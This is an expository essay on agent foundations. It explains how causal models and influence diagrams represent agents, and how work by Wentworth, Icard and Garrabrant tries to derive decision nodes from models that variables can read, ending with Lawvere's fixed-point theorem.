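# Representing agents in causal models without declaring any node an agent

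## What a causal model contains, and what a decision node adds

A causal model is a mathematical description of what influences what in a system, such as how rain affects a harvest or how a drug affects a patient. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists use causal models to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of the system. Many of these systems contain agents, meaning things that act for the sake of some outcome, such as people, firms, animals and some computer programs. Modellers usually put an agent into a causal model by declaring one. They mark some variables as decisions and others as measures of how well the agent is doing, then assume that the agent makes the decisions that score best on those measures.

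This works as long as everyone agrees on which things are agents. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what makes a thing an agent, because the modeller has already decided which things are agents. This question belongs to agent foundations, a field between philosophy, mathematics and computer science that studies what agents are and how they reason. Researchers in the field have therefore tried to represent agents using only the ordinary contents of a causal model. To judge their attempts, we need to know what a causal model ordinarily contains and what declaring an agent adds to it.

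### A tank, a gauge and a mission

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* describes a vehicle that needs a full tank to complete its mission, and a gauge that indicates whether the tank is full. The three variables are Tank, Gauge and Mission. In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and X is then a parent of Y. Here, arrows run from Tank to Gauge and from Tank to Mission, but no arrow joins Gauge and Mission.

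A structural causal model is a causal graph plus an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its parents and some random noise. With made-up numbers (Shachter gives none), the equations could be:

- Tank := full or empty, on the toss of a fair coin
- Gauge := whatever Tank is, except that one time in ten the gauge errs and shows the opposite
- Mission := success if Tank is full, failure otherwise

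The sign ":=" shows that causation runs from the right-hand side of a structural equation to the left, whereas ordinary equations are symmetric, as Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. The noise in each equation stands for everything else that affects the variable (the state of the wiring, in the gauge's case). Sjölander assumes that the noise terms are independent, so if two variables share a cause that the graph leaves out, that cause needs to be added as a separate variable.

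If someone looks at the gauge and it reads full, the tank is full nine times out of ten, so the probability of success given that reading is 0.9. If someone instead opens the dashboard and jams the needle at full, the needle carries no information about the tank, and the probability of success stays at 0.5. The first case is observing, or conditioning, and the second is an intervention, written do(Gauge = full). To compute the intervention's effects, one replaces the gauge's equation with the constant "full", leaves the other equations alone and works out what follows. Where a constant would be too crude, an intervention can put in a different equation, which is called a soft intervention.

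Statistics alone can't determine which way the arrows go. Shachter compares the graph above with a second one, in which Gauge points to Tank and Tank points to Mission. Both fit exactly the same probabilities, but under the second graph, jamming the needle at full would fill the tank.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reviews a three-level hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is prediction from correlations, the middle is interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened, given what did happen. If the gauge read full and the mission failed, then the tank was empty and the gauge erred. To work out what a full tank would have changed, one keeps the gauge's error, sets Tank to full and recomputes. The mission then succeeds, and the gauge, still wrong, reads empty.

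Shachter defines a causal graph by imagining a decision maker who takes control of a variable. The graph is causal if cutting that variable's incoming arrows and turning it into a decision gives a valid model. An account of agents based on this definition would be circular, because the definition already assumes a decision maker. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a definition based on replacing equations, which mentions no decision maker. That definition does assume a specified procedure for setting each variable. Somebody carries out that procedure in practice, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who they are or what they want.

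### Influence diagrams

According to *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s and replaced the more awkward decision trees. The founding text is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s. They wanted a description of a decision problem that people without mathematical training could read.

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes are the ordinary variables met so far. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are variables that Shachter describes as completely under the decision maker's control. Utility nodes, which he calls value nodes, measure what the decision maker cares about. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information arrow, which means the decision maker will have seen that variable before choosing. Everything in the diagram contributes to a good decision, including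 variables the decision maker never sees, so Shachter warns against reading the information arrows as a list of what the decision depends on.

The tank example becomes a decision problem if the vehicle is an aircraft and the pilot's decision, Launch, replaces Mission. An information arrow runs from Gauge to Launch. Tank and Launch both point to a utility node, which is 10 for launching with a full tank, −20 for launching with an empty one, and 0 for staying on the ground.

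At this stage Tank and Gauge have equations but Launch does not. Its equation will be a decision rule, or policy, which is a function from the available information to an action. The modeller finds it by solving for the best rule. If the gauge reads full, launching yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If it reads empty, launching yields 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 on average. The best rule is therefore to launch exactly when the gauge reads full, which yields 3.5 on average. Without the information arrow, the pilot would have to choose without seeing the gauge. Launching would then yield −5 on average, so the best rule would be not to launch, for a payoff of 0, which means that seeing the gauge is worth 3.5 to her.

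Once the modeller has the rule, Launch := Gauge, Launch looks like any other variable. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, make the general point that a decision rule has the same mathematical form as the probability table of a chance node. When every decision has a rule, the network is an ordinary one with no decisions.

A decision node adds a standing instruction to recompute its variable's equation whenever the rest of the model changes. The instruction doesn't appear in the graph, so the modeller has to carry it out from outside. Jamming the needle again shows its effect. In the ordinary model with Launch := Gauge, do(Gauge = full) makes the aircraft launch every time, at an average of −5. In the influence diagram, the result depends on when the intervention happens. Kenton and colleagues, following Hammond and colleagues, separate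 interventions that come after the agents have settled on their rules from interventions that come before, which the agents know about and can adapt to. If the pilot has already settled on her rule, she still launches every time and averages −5. If she knows about the jammed needle before choosing her rule, the modeller has to solve the problem again with a useless gauge, and the new best rule is to stay on the ground.

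A model with several agents needs more machinery outside the graph. Koller and Milch (journal version 2003) give an example with two neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but Bob's tree is in the way, and she can poison it. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see that the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came. Each agent has their own decision and utility nodes. Instead of one best rule, the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of rules where no agent gains by changing only their own.

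Alice can't work out whether she should poison the tree without knowing Bob's rule for calling the doctor. Bob can choose his rule without knowing hers, because he sees the state of the tree, and the poison can kill it only by making it sick. Koller and Milch call this dependence between decision rules strategic relevance, and they draw it in a separate graph. They did this for computational reasons, since knowing which rules depend on each other can help break a big game into smaller ones. But using a separate graph also leaves some of the most agent-like facts about Alice and Bob out of the diagram of what influences what.

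Neither the original influence diagrams nor Koller and Milch's multi-agent version had to be causal in the sense of the tank example. Hammond and colleagues place the multi-agent diagrams on the lowest of Pearl's levels, prediction, and add interventions and counterfactuals to build causal games. In a causal game, a decision node still has no distribution until an agent chooses one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes decision variables as "parameter-less", and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still defines its diagrams with chance, decision and utility variables given at the start. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), decision variables are roughly what control theorists call control variables, so the convention isn't limited to this literature.

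### What the label assumes

A modeller who calls Launch a decision makes four claims. The pilot sets this variable. When she sets it, she knows only the variables with information arrows into Launch. The utility node represents what she wants. And of all the rules available to her, she follows one that maximises expected utility, given the true probabilities in the rest of the diagram. The last claim is the strongest, but also the easiest to relax. Hammond and colleagues allow other principles of choice in place of exact optimisation, but the modeller still has to supply a principle for each decision, because the graph doesn't specify one.

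Whether a node is labelled a decision also depends on whose diagram it is. Shachter describes a screening test for a disease. In the patient's diagram, Treatment is a decision node. In the diagram of the health provider who is considering whether to offer the test, Treatment is a chance node, because it is someone else's choice and therefore uncertain. Nothing about the treatment or the patient differs between the two diagrams. This convention is sensible for decision analysis, where the analyst has a client and the decision nodes represent what the client can act on, but it can't be used to determine which things in the world are agents.

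Calling a node a decision need not imply that the choice has no causes. In a forum post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues model a man's decision to run his sprinkler as a random variable with two outcomes. They require that the decision could go either way, but it can still be influenced and predicted. So a decision can have an equation from the beginning. Influence diagrams leave the equation out because their purpose is to solve for it.

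A decision node is a "primitive agent type", a kind of node that the formalism assumes and does not explain. Utility nodes are also primitives of this kind, since a utility is just a number unless someone pursues it. A reductive account of agency uses no such primitives and builds agents entirely out of things that are not agents. It is reductive in the philosophical sense, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, and it no more implies that agents are an illusion than the physicists' account implies that heat is.

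### Two complaints

In practice, the modeller may get the labels wrong. Kenton and colleagues observe that modellers often just assume the causal model "without much justification", and that an analysis built on a wrong model can be wrong too. DeepMind (2022), announcing their paper, asked how anyone knows that an influence diagram accurately models the system it depicts. The question seems pedantic for a pilot, but less so for the cases Kenton and colleagues raise, such as a person who is almost perfectly agentic in one setting and easily manipulated in another, or a machine-learning system that behaves like an agent although no single component is one. An influence diagram has no internal check on whether the labels are right. A modeller can give a falling rock a decision node and a utility node for reaching the ground, and the mathematics will still work.

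Someone could fully accept this worry and still use decision nodes, asking only for a better procedure for deciding where to put them.

The second complaint is more fundamental and draws on *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, acting on it through a controller, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She is inside the thing she is trying to affect, smaller than it, and made of the same sort of parts. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, because the theory treats the agent as a different sort of stuff from its environment, and they find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational action.

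Their target is wider than influence diagrams, but influence diagrams fit the description well. Every chance node has an equation that relates it to the rest of the world, whereas the decision node's behaviour comes from an optimisation outside the model. The pilot is a physical thing, though, and causes such as her training, eyesight and sleep affect whether she launches. A complete causal model of the airfield would have equations for all of these causes and no decision node.

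A useful model leaves most things out, so an analyst can sensibly use a rectangle as shorthand for a pilot. But we should then be able to say what the full version is and under what conditions the shorthand gives correct answers. An analyst choosing when to launch doesn't need to know this, but it is most of what someone studying agency wants to know.

### Four demands on a replacement

Between them the complaints suggest what a replacement for the decision node would have to do.

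1. No node is labelled in advance. Every variable starts out as the same kind of thing, with an equation, including whatever later turns out to be a decision or a goal.
2. The result predicts something that an ordinary node would not.
3. The account says which variables are decisions and which are goals, as an output.
4. Someone can derive the agent-containing model from a lower-level model that has no agents in it.

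The first demand is easy to meet on its own. Writing Launch := Gauge and erasing the rectangle removes the label, but it also removes the agent, leaving only a variable that copies the gauge. The second demand rules this out. This wired launcher and the pilot behave identically in ordinary operation, but they differ after a change that the pilot can learn about, such as the jammed needle. A replacement has to reproduce the pilot's response to such changes without the modeller solving the problem again.

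The third demand addresses the practical complaint. Kenton and colleagues say an advantage of their definition is that the modeller need not know beforehand who the decision maker is or what they are optimising. The fourth demand responds to Demski and Garrabrant. It is separate from the third because a modeller with a perfectly reliable test for decision nodes could draw every rectangle correctly and still not know how a pilot comes to exist in a world of tanks and gauges.

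Sjölander's own model has no decision node, but it still specifies in advance what counts as the act and the utility. He uses the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking has an equation, like every other variable. To represent how people choose, he adds two ordinary variables, one for the agent's own model of the world and one for the decision theory the agent follows, which together determine the act. If the agent follows causal decision theory, it does whatever has the highest expected utility under intervention, according to its own model. This goes a good way towards meeting the second demand, since changing the agent's model can change the act. But Sjölander writes the maximisation into the act's equation by hand, which is enough for his purpose of comparing decision theories. A reductive account would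 still have to explain where that equation comes from, and what it means for one variable in a causal model to contain a model.

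## Writing the causal model as an object that a variable can refer to

Sjölander gave his agent a variable for its own model of the world. The model therefore has to be something a variable can take as its value, such as a number or a piece of text. The equations of the tank example are not yet in that form. The modeller reads them and computes with them, but no equation takes the whole list of equations as an input.

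### The model behind the bar

The first step is to make the model explicit in the notation. John Wentworth's *Logical Representation of Causal Models* (johnswentworth, 2020) treats P[X|Y], the probability of X given Y, as short for P[X|Y, M], where M is the model. Wentworth takes this from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who counts the model as part of the given information in his probability textbook. He expects some readers to find this trivial.

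The tank example shows why this matters. Given a full reading, the probability of success was 0.9 with a working gauge and 0.5 with a jammed one. In the short notation, both numbers are P[Mission = success | Gauge = full], so one expression has two values. The reading is the same in both cases, and only the model differs.

For a die, M is a list of six statements, from P[X=1|M] = 1/6 to P[X=6|M] = 1/6. To find the probability of rolling a 1, one looks up the first statement and reads off 1/6. A rule that Wentworth illustrates with a computer crash keeps this from being circular. Someone calculates the probability of X from some data, gets p, and then loses the data in the crash. If she remembers p, she should still give X the probability p. A probability stated in M works like the remembered p. Calculating with a model is then a derivation in logic whose axioms are the contents of M and the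 laws of probability and arithmetic.

A causal model needs a graph, G, and a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents. For the tank, M contains:

- G: Tank → Gauge, Tank → Mission
- P[Tank = full | M] = 0.5
- P[Gauge = full | Tank = full, M] = 0.9, and P[Gauge = full | Tank = empty, M] = 0.1
- P[Mission = success | Tank = full, M] = 1, and P[Mission = success | Tank = empty, M] = 0

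The definition of M mentions M. This is harmless because the definition contains only the name "M", not a second copy of the list. A lease refers to itself in the same way when one of its clauses begins "under this lease".

### Interventions as a map from models to models

With M explicit, an intervention is an operation that takes one model and returns another. Jamming the needle gives M′ = do(Gauge = full, M). The operation deletes the arrow into Gauge and replaces Gauge's line with P[Gauge = full | M′] = 1. The other lines carry over, with M′ in place of M. Bayes' rule then gives the two numbers:

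- P[Mission = success | Gauge = full, M] = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9
- P[Mission = success | Gauge = full, M′] = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

M′ is itself a model, so do() can apply to it again, for example to describe an airfield where someone has jammed the needle and also filled the tank. M is still available, so the two models can be compared. Suppose a mechanic thinks it equally likely that the gauge works normally (M) and that it is jammed at full (M′). The gauge then reads full and the mission fails. The probability of both happening is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 under M and 0.5 under M′, so the odds are now ten to one that the needle is jammed. Wentworth ranks this kind of comparison first among the practical reasons for writing models explicitly.

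Counterfactuals need more than the list above. Wentworth restricts them to structural models, in which all the randomness comes from variables without parents, but here Gauge is random and has a parent. In the structural version of the tank example, a gauge that wrongly read full would have read empty if the tank had been full. But the same probabilities also fit a gauge with two unrelated faults, one that occurs only when the tank is full and one that occurs only when it is empty. If the tank had been full, that gauge would have read full with probability 0.9. The statements in M don't determine which kind of gauge this is. An advantage of writing M as logic is that one can prove this, since it is a fact about what follows from the axioms.

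Wentworth's formula for counterfactuals conditions the new model on all the other observed values. In the tank example, this would mean conditioning do(Tank = full, M) on a failed mission, which is impossible with a full tank. The usual procedure avoids this by carrying over only the noise.

The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, follows the usual procedure in an example with a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts one step ahead and moves one step per turn. The hare rests three turns in four and otherwise jumps between one and seven steps. In the observed run, the hare jumps one step, rests, then jumps three steps and draws level on the third turn. To find out what would have happened without the first jump, Icard first fixes the random choices to match the observed run, then holds the hare at its starting point for the first turn. On the third turn the hare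 is at 3 and the tortoise is at 4, so the hare has not caught up.

### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. The distinction also applies to longer texts. A cook uses a recipe by following it, while an editor who shortens the recipe without following it only mentions it.

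Wentworth's post doesn't use these terms, but the distinction applies to variables once M is explicit. Every variable uses M, because M fixes how it behaves. Gauge, for example, has Tank and some noise as inputs, and M specifies how they combine but is not itself an input.

Suppose a variable called Count equals the number of arrows in M. Count is 2 for the tank model and 1 for M′. It changes because the intervention edited the model, which is Count's input. The needle's position has no effect on Count.

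An ordinary variable depends on its own line in M and on the lines of the variables upstream of it. A variable with M as an input can respond to a change anywhere in M, including in the lines for its own effects, which makes it useful for representing actions that an agent computes from a model. Count responds in this way but is not an agent, so having a model as an input isn't enough to make something an agent. If M includes Count among its variables, Count's input is a model that contains Count. This is easy to handle when the task is counting arrows, but can cause problems when the task is predicting Count's own value.

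Probability notation doesn't show whether a variable only uses the model or also mentions it, because M appears after the conditioning bar for every variable. Structural equations do show this. For example, Gauge := f(Tank, noise) only uses the model, while Count := g(M) also takes it as an argument.

### Models as programs

Wentworth chose logical statements because they put models and ordinary information into one language. Using structural equations alone would have meant tracking more kinds of object. Programs are the main alternative, with the practical advantage that source code is already text that another program can take as input.

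Wentworth has also written causal models in a made-up programming language called Clunc, in which one kind of object serves as both model and function. A small example has four lines: x = 4, constant = 3, linear = 2x + constant, and result = x² + linear. Here linear is 11 and result is 27. In Clunc, do() copies the model with a line overridden. Setting x to 2 gives linear = 7 and result = 11. Setting linear to 0 leaves x at 4 and gives result = 16. An ordinary function lets its caller change only the inputs its author listed, whereas do() can override any line, just as someone can intervene on any variable in a causal graph. Lines can also be random, and each copy draws new random values. So do() gives interventions, but a counterfactual would need some way to reuse the original random values.

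A Clunc model can also call copies of itself. The factorial of n is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and slightly shortened, Wentworth's model of it is:

- n := 4
- rest := the result line of do(factorial, n = n − 1)
- result := 1 if n is 0, and n × rest otherwise

The second line makes a copy in which n is 3. That copy's second line makes another in which n is 2, and so on down to 0, where the result is 1. The results for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 1, 2, 6 and 24. The copy for 0 also has a second line, which would make a copy with n = −1, then −2, and so on forever. The calculation still stops because Clunc evaluates a line only when its value is needed. The three lines therefore describe an infinite causal graph, with one block of variables for each copy.

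Copying also shortens the description of large finite models. Wentworth's example is a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. It starts with a model of one NAND gate (a basic component of digital logic) with realistic noisy voltages. Four NAND gates make an XOR gate, which detects whether its two inputs differ. Two XOR gates and three more NAND gates add one binary digit, and a chain of 32 of these units makes the whole circuit. The circuit contains 352 copies of the gate model, and an engineer can correct all of them by changing that model once.

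### What general programs change

Icard works with Turing machines, which can carry out any computation. For him an intervention is a computable function that takes the code of a program and returns the code of a new one, in which the chosen variables have their new values from the start and no later instruction can change them.

A causal model written as a program can give different answers from structural equations. In one of Icard's examples, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each help him if he were in trouble, unless the other was already going. Each looks once, sees nobody, gets ready, and sets off without looking again. In the program for this story, an intervention that puts Alf in trouble sends both neighbours to him. If the intervention also makes Bea go from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home.

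No set of structural equations with these variables gives both answers. If trouble for Alf leads to both neighbours going, then fixing Bea at "going" gives her the value she would have had anyway, so Cam must still go. The program can give both answers because "Bea is going" is false early in the run and true later, and the intervention makes it true throughout. To get the same result from equations, a modeller would need one variable for Bea early on and another for Bea later. Clunc also requires two variables, because each variable in it gets a value only once. So two modellers can agree on everything that actually happens and still disagree about the effect of do() if one writes equations and the other writes a program that overwrites its variables.

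It can also be impossible to work out the causal graph from a program. Icard counts X as a direct cause of Y if some change in X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. A search through all pairs of interventions will eventually find such a change if one exists, but may never end if none does. No other method works for every program, because a program can run an arbitrary calculation on X and write the answer to Y. X is then a direct cause of Y exactly when the calculation gives different answers for different inputs, which no general procedure can determine. In Wentworth's logical version, M includes its graph explicitly, so a variable with M as an input has access to the arrows, but it might have no way to compute them if its input were only a program.

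In exchange, programs can describe situations without a fixed number of variables. Icard imagines students arriving for an exam, mostly without pencils. A student counts as prepared if she brought a pencil or if there are enough spare ones for everybody who needs one. All of them turn out to be prepared, and the question is whether five more students would have been prepared too. They certainly would if some mechanism guarantees as many spare pencils as students, but probably not if there just happened to be enough. For someone who doesn't know whether such a mechanism exists, learning that everyone is prepared makes the mechanism more likely, so the probability that five more students would have been prepared lies somewhere in between.

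Adding five students adds variables to the model for whether each one brought a pencil and whether each is prepared. A fixed graph would have to include these variables in advance. The program loops over the students, so intervening on the number of students changes which variables exist.

### Quoting a model

Programming languages already have a way to refer to code. Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, use it to ask whether a student's belief in her own ability helps her succeed at a research project. This is hard to tell because skill affects both belief and success. They write two candidate models as short programs, one in which success depends on skill and belief, and one in which it depends only on skill.

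Interventions are functions that edit the code. A hypothetical pill that fixes the student's confidence replaces the line for belief with the constant 5. Encouragement from an adviser adds 3 to average belief. A skills test adds 2 to average skill, since the student may learn something from taking it, and divides the spread in belief by 100, since she now has a better idea of how good she is. The last two are soft interventions, which are as easy to write as the first.

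Witty and colleagues simulated ten students in each of four conditions (the three interventions and no intervention), using a model in which belief affected success. Given only the students who received no intervention, their method assigned a low probability to an arrow from belief to success. The probability rose as they added the experimental data. The simulation shows that the method works, but with only one true model and forty students, it doesn't show that the method scales. Witty and colleagues expect larger models to need more powerful inference methods.

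Each candidate model in their code sits inside a block that opens with the word "quote", which makes the programming language, Julia, store the enclosed lines as data instead of running them. The editing functions refer to the model, and a separate interpreter then uses it to generate simulated students. But only code outside the model refers to it. The students' beliefs about their ability are numbers, and no variable describing a student takes the model's code as an input.

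### When a notation can't quote itself

A variable can refer to a causal model only if the notation allows its own models as values. Wentworth designed a Python library for this and set out its principles in *Trace*. He wanted to write algorithms that turn one computation into another, to ask what would have happened if any variable had been different without choosing the variable beforehand, and eventually to represent agents that model themselves.

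A model in Trace is a "context", a table that gives an expression for each name. A "symbol" is a name together with the context in which to look it up, so the same name can have different values in different contexts. Calling a function means copying a context and changing some of its expressions. For example, the context {x: 1, y: 2, z: x + y} has z = 3, and a copy with y changed to 3 has z = 4.

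A program can calculate both halves of a symbol, so it can determine what depends on what while it runs. This happens whenever a program contains an "if". For example, the line "use the gauge if it works, otherwise the dipstick" depends on different variables in different runs. The same feature lets an algorithm base its choices on the structure of another computation. Wentworth draws a causal model treated as data as a "cloud", and according to *Trace*, this feature provides the clouds needed to build agents without a primitive agent type.

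References by name can easily go wrong. An adder circuit in the same post uses the letter C for both the incoming and outgoing carry digits. A human reader can tell which is which, but if the definitions are taken literally, the second replaces the first, and the circuit's output feeds back into its own input.

A model that copies itself, such as the factorial model, raises a further problem because one of its lines has to refer to the whole context. Trace looks up a symbol only in the symbol's own context, and the factorial context has lines for n and result, among others, but not for itself. Trace lacks lexical scope, the rule by which most programming languages would go on to search the surrounding code. Writing out the context in full doesn't help either, because each copy would need another copy inside it, without end.

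Wentworth gets around this by giving the factorial context a dummy line called "factorial" and putting that context inside an outer one, where "factorial" names the inner context. He then intervenes on the inner context to replace the dummy line with a pointer to the factorial context. He thinks the lack of lexical scope is annoying in a programming language but probably good in a data structure. Clunc and the logical notation also rely on self-reference, but their readers already know what "factorial" and "M" stand for, whereas an algorithm that processes a model as data needs the pointer.

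## Making an action depend on a model of its own consequences

Once a variable can take a causal model as its input, an action can depend on the consequences the model predicts for it. Everyday explanations of behaviour have this form. For example, a man takes an umbrella because it will keep him dry. He stays dry after he takes the umbrella, so staying dry can't have caused him to take it. The cause is the connection between taking the umbrella and staying dry, or his belief in that connection.

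### The type of agency

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, expressed this idea as the formula *(A → B) → A* in a short 2018 forum post. He described the post as a rant with type errors, but Wentworth's account of agents in causal models starts from it.

The formula (A → B) → A is a type, which describes what a function takes in and returns. If A is a set of actions and B a set of outcomes, a function of type A → B takes an action and returns an outcome, so it is a model of what each action leads to. A function of type (A → B) → A takes a whole model of this kind and returns an action. Garrabrant first reads the arrows as causal, so that the causal relationship from A to B causes A to happen, and then adds that they can also stand for functions.

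His standard example is argmax, which takes a function from A to the set of real numbers R and returns an element of A where the function is largest. For the pilot whose gauge reads full, launching is worth 7 and staying on the ground is worth 0, so argmax returns "launch". Max would return the number 7, so its type is (A → R) → R.

Garrabrant also offers gradient descent as an example, which he admits is more of a stretch. Gradient descent searches for a low value of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. If the function is x² and the current point is 3, the slope is 6, so a small change in x changes the function by about six times as much. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves x by −0.1 × 6 = −0.6, to 2.4, and the function falls from 9 to 5.76. The input is a function from small changes in x to small changes in the result, and the output is a small change in x, so the type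 has the right shape. Unlike argmax, gradient descent uses only the function's behavior near the current point.

A reader of Garrabrant's post gives natural selection as another example, which spreads a mutation because of the mutation's effect on fitness. White fur becomes common in snowy places because it hides the animal. Nothing in this process needs to contain a model of snow or fur, so A depends on the real relationship between A and B. The man's choice to take an umbrella depends on his beliefs about that relationship, so he would take it even if it leaked without his knowing. Garrabrant's formula covers both readings. Wentworth chose the reading that involves a model because a causal graph can represent it.

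### The cloud and the strange loop

In a January 2020 post, Wentworth starts with a causal graph of two variables, A → B. He draws a cloud around the graph and an arrow from the cloud to A. The cloud stands for a model M of everything inside it, and the arrow means that some computation on M determines A.

The arrows among the variables don't form a cycle, although the drawing looks circular because A is inside the cloud and the cloud points to A. A depends on the equation for B, which is available before anyone acts. The value of B comes afterwards and depends on the value of A. Wentworth calls this a strange loop, a term he takes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

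His example is an investor who can stake any amount A from 0 to 1 dollars and receives a payout B. He gives no numbers, so suppose that the payout is 1.5 times the stake. The equations are:

- A := the stake a, between 0 and 1, for which do(A = a, M) gives the largest value of B − A
- B := 1.5A

The investor's net gain is half of whatever she stakes, so A = 1. The do() in the first equation also avoids a regress. M contains the line that defines A, and that line refers to M, but do(A = a, M) replaces the line with a constant before B is calculated. The investor can therefore compare stakes without predicting which one she will choose.

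As with Count, probability notation hides the dependence on M. In the ordinary model A → B, A has no parents, so its probability is P[A | M]. The investor's stake depends only on M, so its probability is also P[A | M]. The notation therefore doesn't distinguish the stake from an ordinary parentless variable that happens to equal 1.

Wentworth's answer is that the two come apart only when the model changes. An edit to the line for B can change the investor's stake, but not an ordinary variable with the equation A := 1. This table compares them under several changes:

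| Change | Model-reading investor | Ordinary variable |
|---|---|---|
| None (payout is 1.5A) | stakes 1, gains 0.5 | stakes 1, gains 0.5 |
| Payout becomes 1.2A | stakes 1, gains 0.2 | stakes 1, gains 0.2 |
| Payout becomes 0.9A | stakes 0, gains 0 | stakes 1, loses 0.1 |
| Payout fixed at 0.8 | stakes 0, gains 0.8 | stakes 1, loses 0.2 |
| Stake fixed at 0.5 | stakes 0.5, gains 0.25 | stakes 0.5, gains 0.25 |

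When the payout is fixed at 0.8, the stake no longer affects it, so the investor keeps her dollar and collects the 0.8. With the ordinary variable, the stake remains 1.

Observation under the original payout can't distinguish the two. Most experiments on the stake can't either, since fixing A removes the only equation on which they differ. Changing the payout distinguishes them only if it changes which stake is best, which is why the row for 1.2A doesn't help. Wentworth describes agents as differing from other variables only in their off-equilibrium behaviour, a game theory term for behaviour that would occur only if something departed from the expected course of play. Kenton and colleagues base an experimental test for decisions on a closely related difference.

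### The change has to reach the investor

The investor changes her stake to 0 only if her model includes the new payout before she chooses. If a broker fixes the payout at 0.8 after she has staked her dollar, she loses 0.2, the same loss that the ordinary variable produces. She also loses 0.2 if he fixes it beforehand without telling her. If he tells her that the payout is fixed when it isn't, she stakes nothing and misses a gain of 0.5.

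A commenter on Garrabrant's post distinguishes the outcome an agent aims at from the outcome she gets. Let f be the model the agent uses, t the true relationship between actions and outcomes, and k the function that picks an action from a model. The agent aims at f(k(f)) and gets t(k(f)). When the broker keeps quiet, f is 1.5A and t is fixed at 0.8, so the investor aims at a payout of 1.5 and gets 0.8.

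Wentworth's notation uses one M for both f and t. A reader asked why he didn't distinguish the actual model from the agent's beliefs about it. He replied that a modeller could easily draw two clouds, but that the interesting problems arise when the agent's beliefs and the actual model coincide, as game theorists usually assume. If they differ in a real case, he counts this as a failure of the simplified model that contains the agent.

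This idealisation is reasonable, but it affects what do() means. Fixing the payout at 0.8 changes the investor's stake, so a modeller who simply applied Icard's criterion for direct causes would draw an arrow from B to A. Since there is already an arrow from A to B, the graph would contain a cycle. To avoid this, she has to distinguish changing the payout's value from changing the equation that the investor reads. A late or secret intervention changes only the value and does not affect A, whereas one that the investor knows about also changes the equation in M.

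Because M stands for both the agent's model and the world, the notation can't express the broker's secret. Sjölander can express it by adding a separate variable for the agent's model, but this requires an account of how that model comes to match the world.

### Many models, few actions

Different models can lead to the same action. For example, the investor stakes 1 under both 1.5A and 1.2A. Garrabrant argues that this has to happen, and that the arrow from models to actions must be "lossy".

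Take two actions, 0 and 1, and two outcomes, also 0 and 1. A model assigns an outcome to each action, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 models:

- "always 0", in which both actions lead to outcome 0
- "always 1", in which both lead to outcome 1
- "same", in which each action leads to the outcome with its own number
- "opposite", in which each action leads to the other outcome

Any function of type (A → B) → A assigns one of two actions to each of these four models, so at least two models must get the same action. With ten actions and two outcomes, there are 1,024 models, so some action must be assigned to at least 103 of them.

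Counting like this works for finite sets. Garrabrant gets the general result from a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, Lawvere wanted one theorem behind several arguments, including Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others and Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains unprovable truths. He worked in a cartesian closed category, which is roughly a mathematical setting where the functions from one object to another themselves form an object. Garrabrant also needs to treat functions this way, but ordinary causal graphs have no variables whose values are functions. He sketches a way to add them but isn't sure that it works.

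*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives the core of the proof for ordinary sets. Suppose we assign each element of A a function from A to B, and every such function is assigned to at least one element. Write E(a, x) for the result of applying a's function to x. For any function g from B to B, the function h(x) = g(E(x, x)) goes from A to B, so it is assigned to some element a. This means that E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so g leaves E(a, a) unchanged. So the assignment can include every function from A to B only if every function from B to B has a fixed point.

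If B has at least two elements, some function from B to B has no fixed point, such as the one that swaps 0 and 1, so no complete list exists. Inverting a function that gave every model a different action would produce a complete list, so no such function exists either. This holds whether the set of actions is finite or infinite.

The condition about fixed points matters outside ordinary sets. If B is the interval from 0 to 1 and only continuous functions count, every function from B to itself has a fixed point, so the argument fails. Running the function backwards can also fail, because the reversed function might not be continuous. According to the survey, a category being cartesian closed isn't enough to guarantee fixed points. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, shows that Lawvere's assumptions were stronger than the proof needs, so versions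 of it hold in more settings than his.

The result is not very informative for a single agent. One commenter on Garrabrant's post objects that two functions can obviously have the same argmax, so the theorem is nearly useless here and the word "lossy" makes an ordinary fact sound like a defect. The commenter seems right about the single-agent case. An investor who ignores the difference between 1.5A and 1.2A ignores something that doesn't affect her choice. Garrabrant mainly wanted to use the lossiness in games, where two agents whose actions depend on each other can form a cycle.

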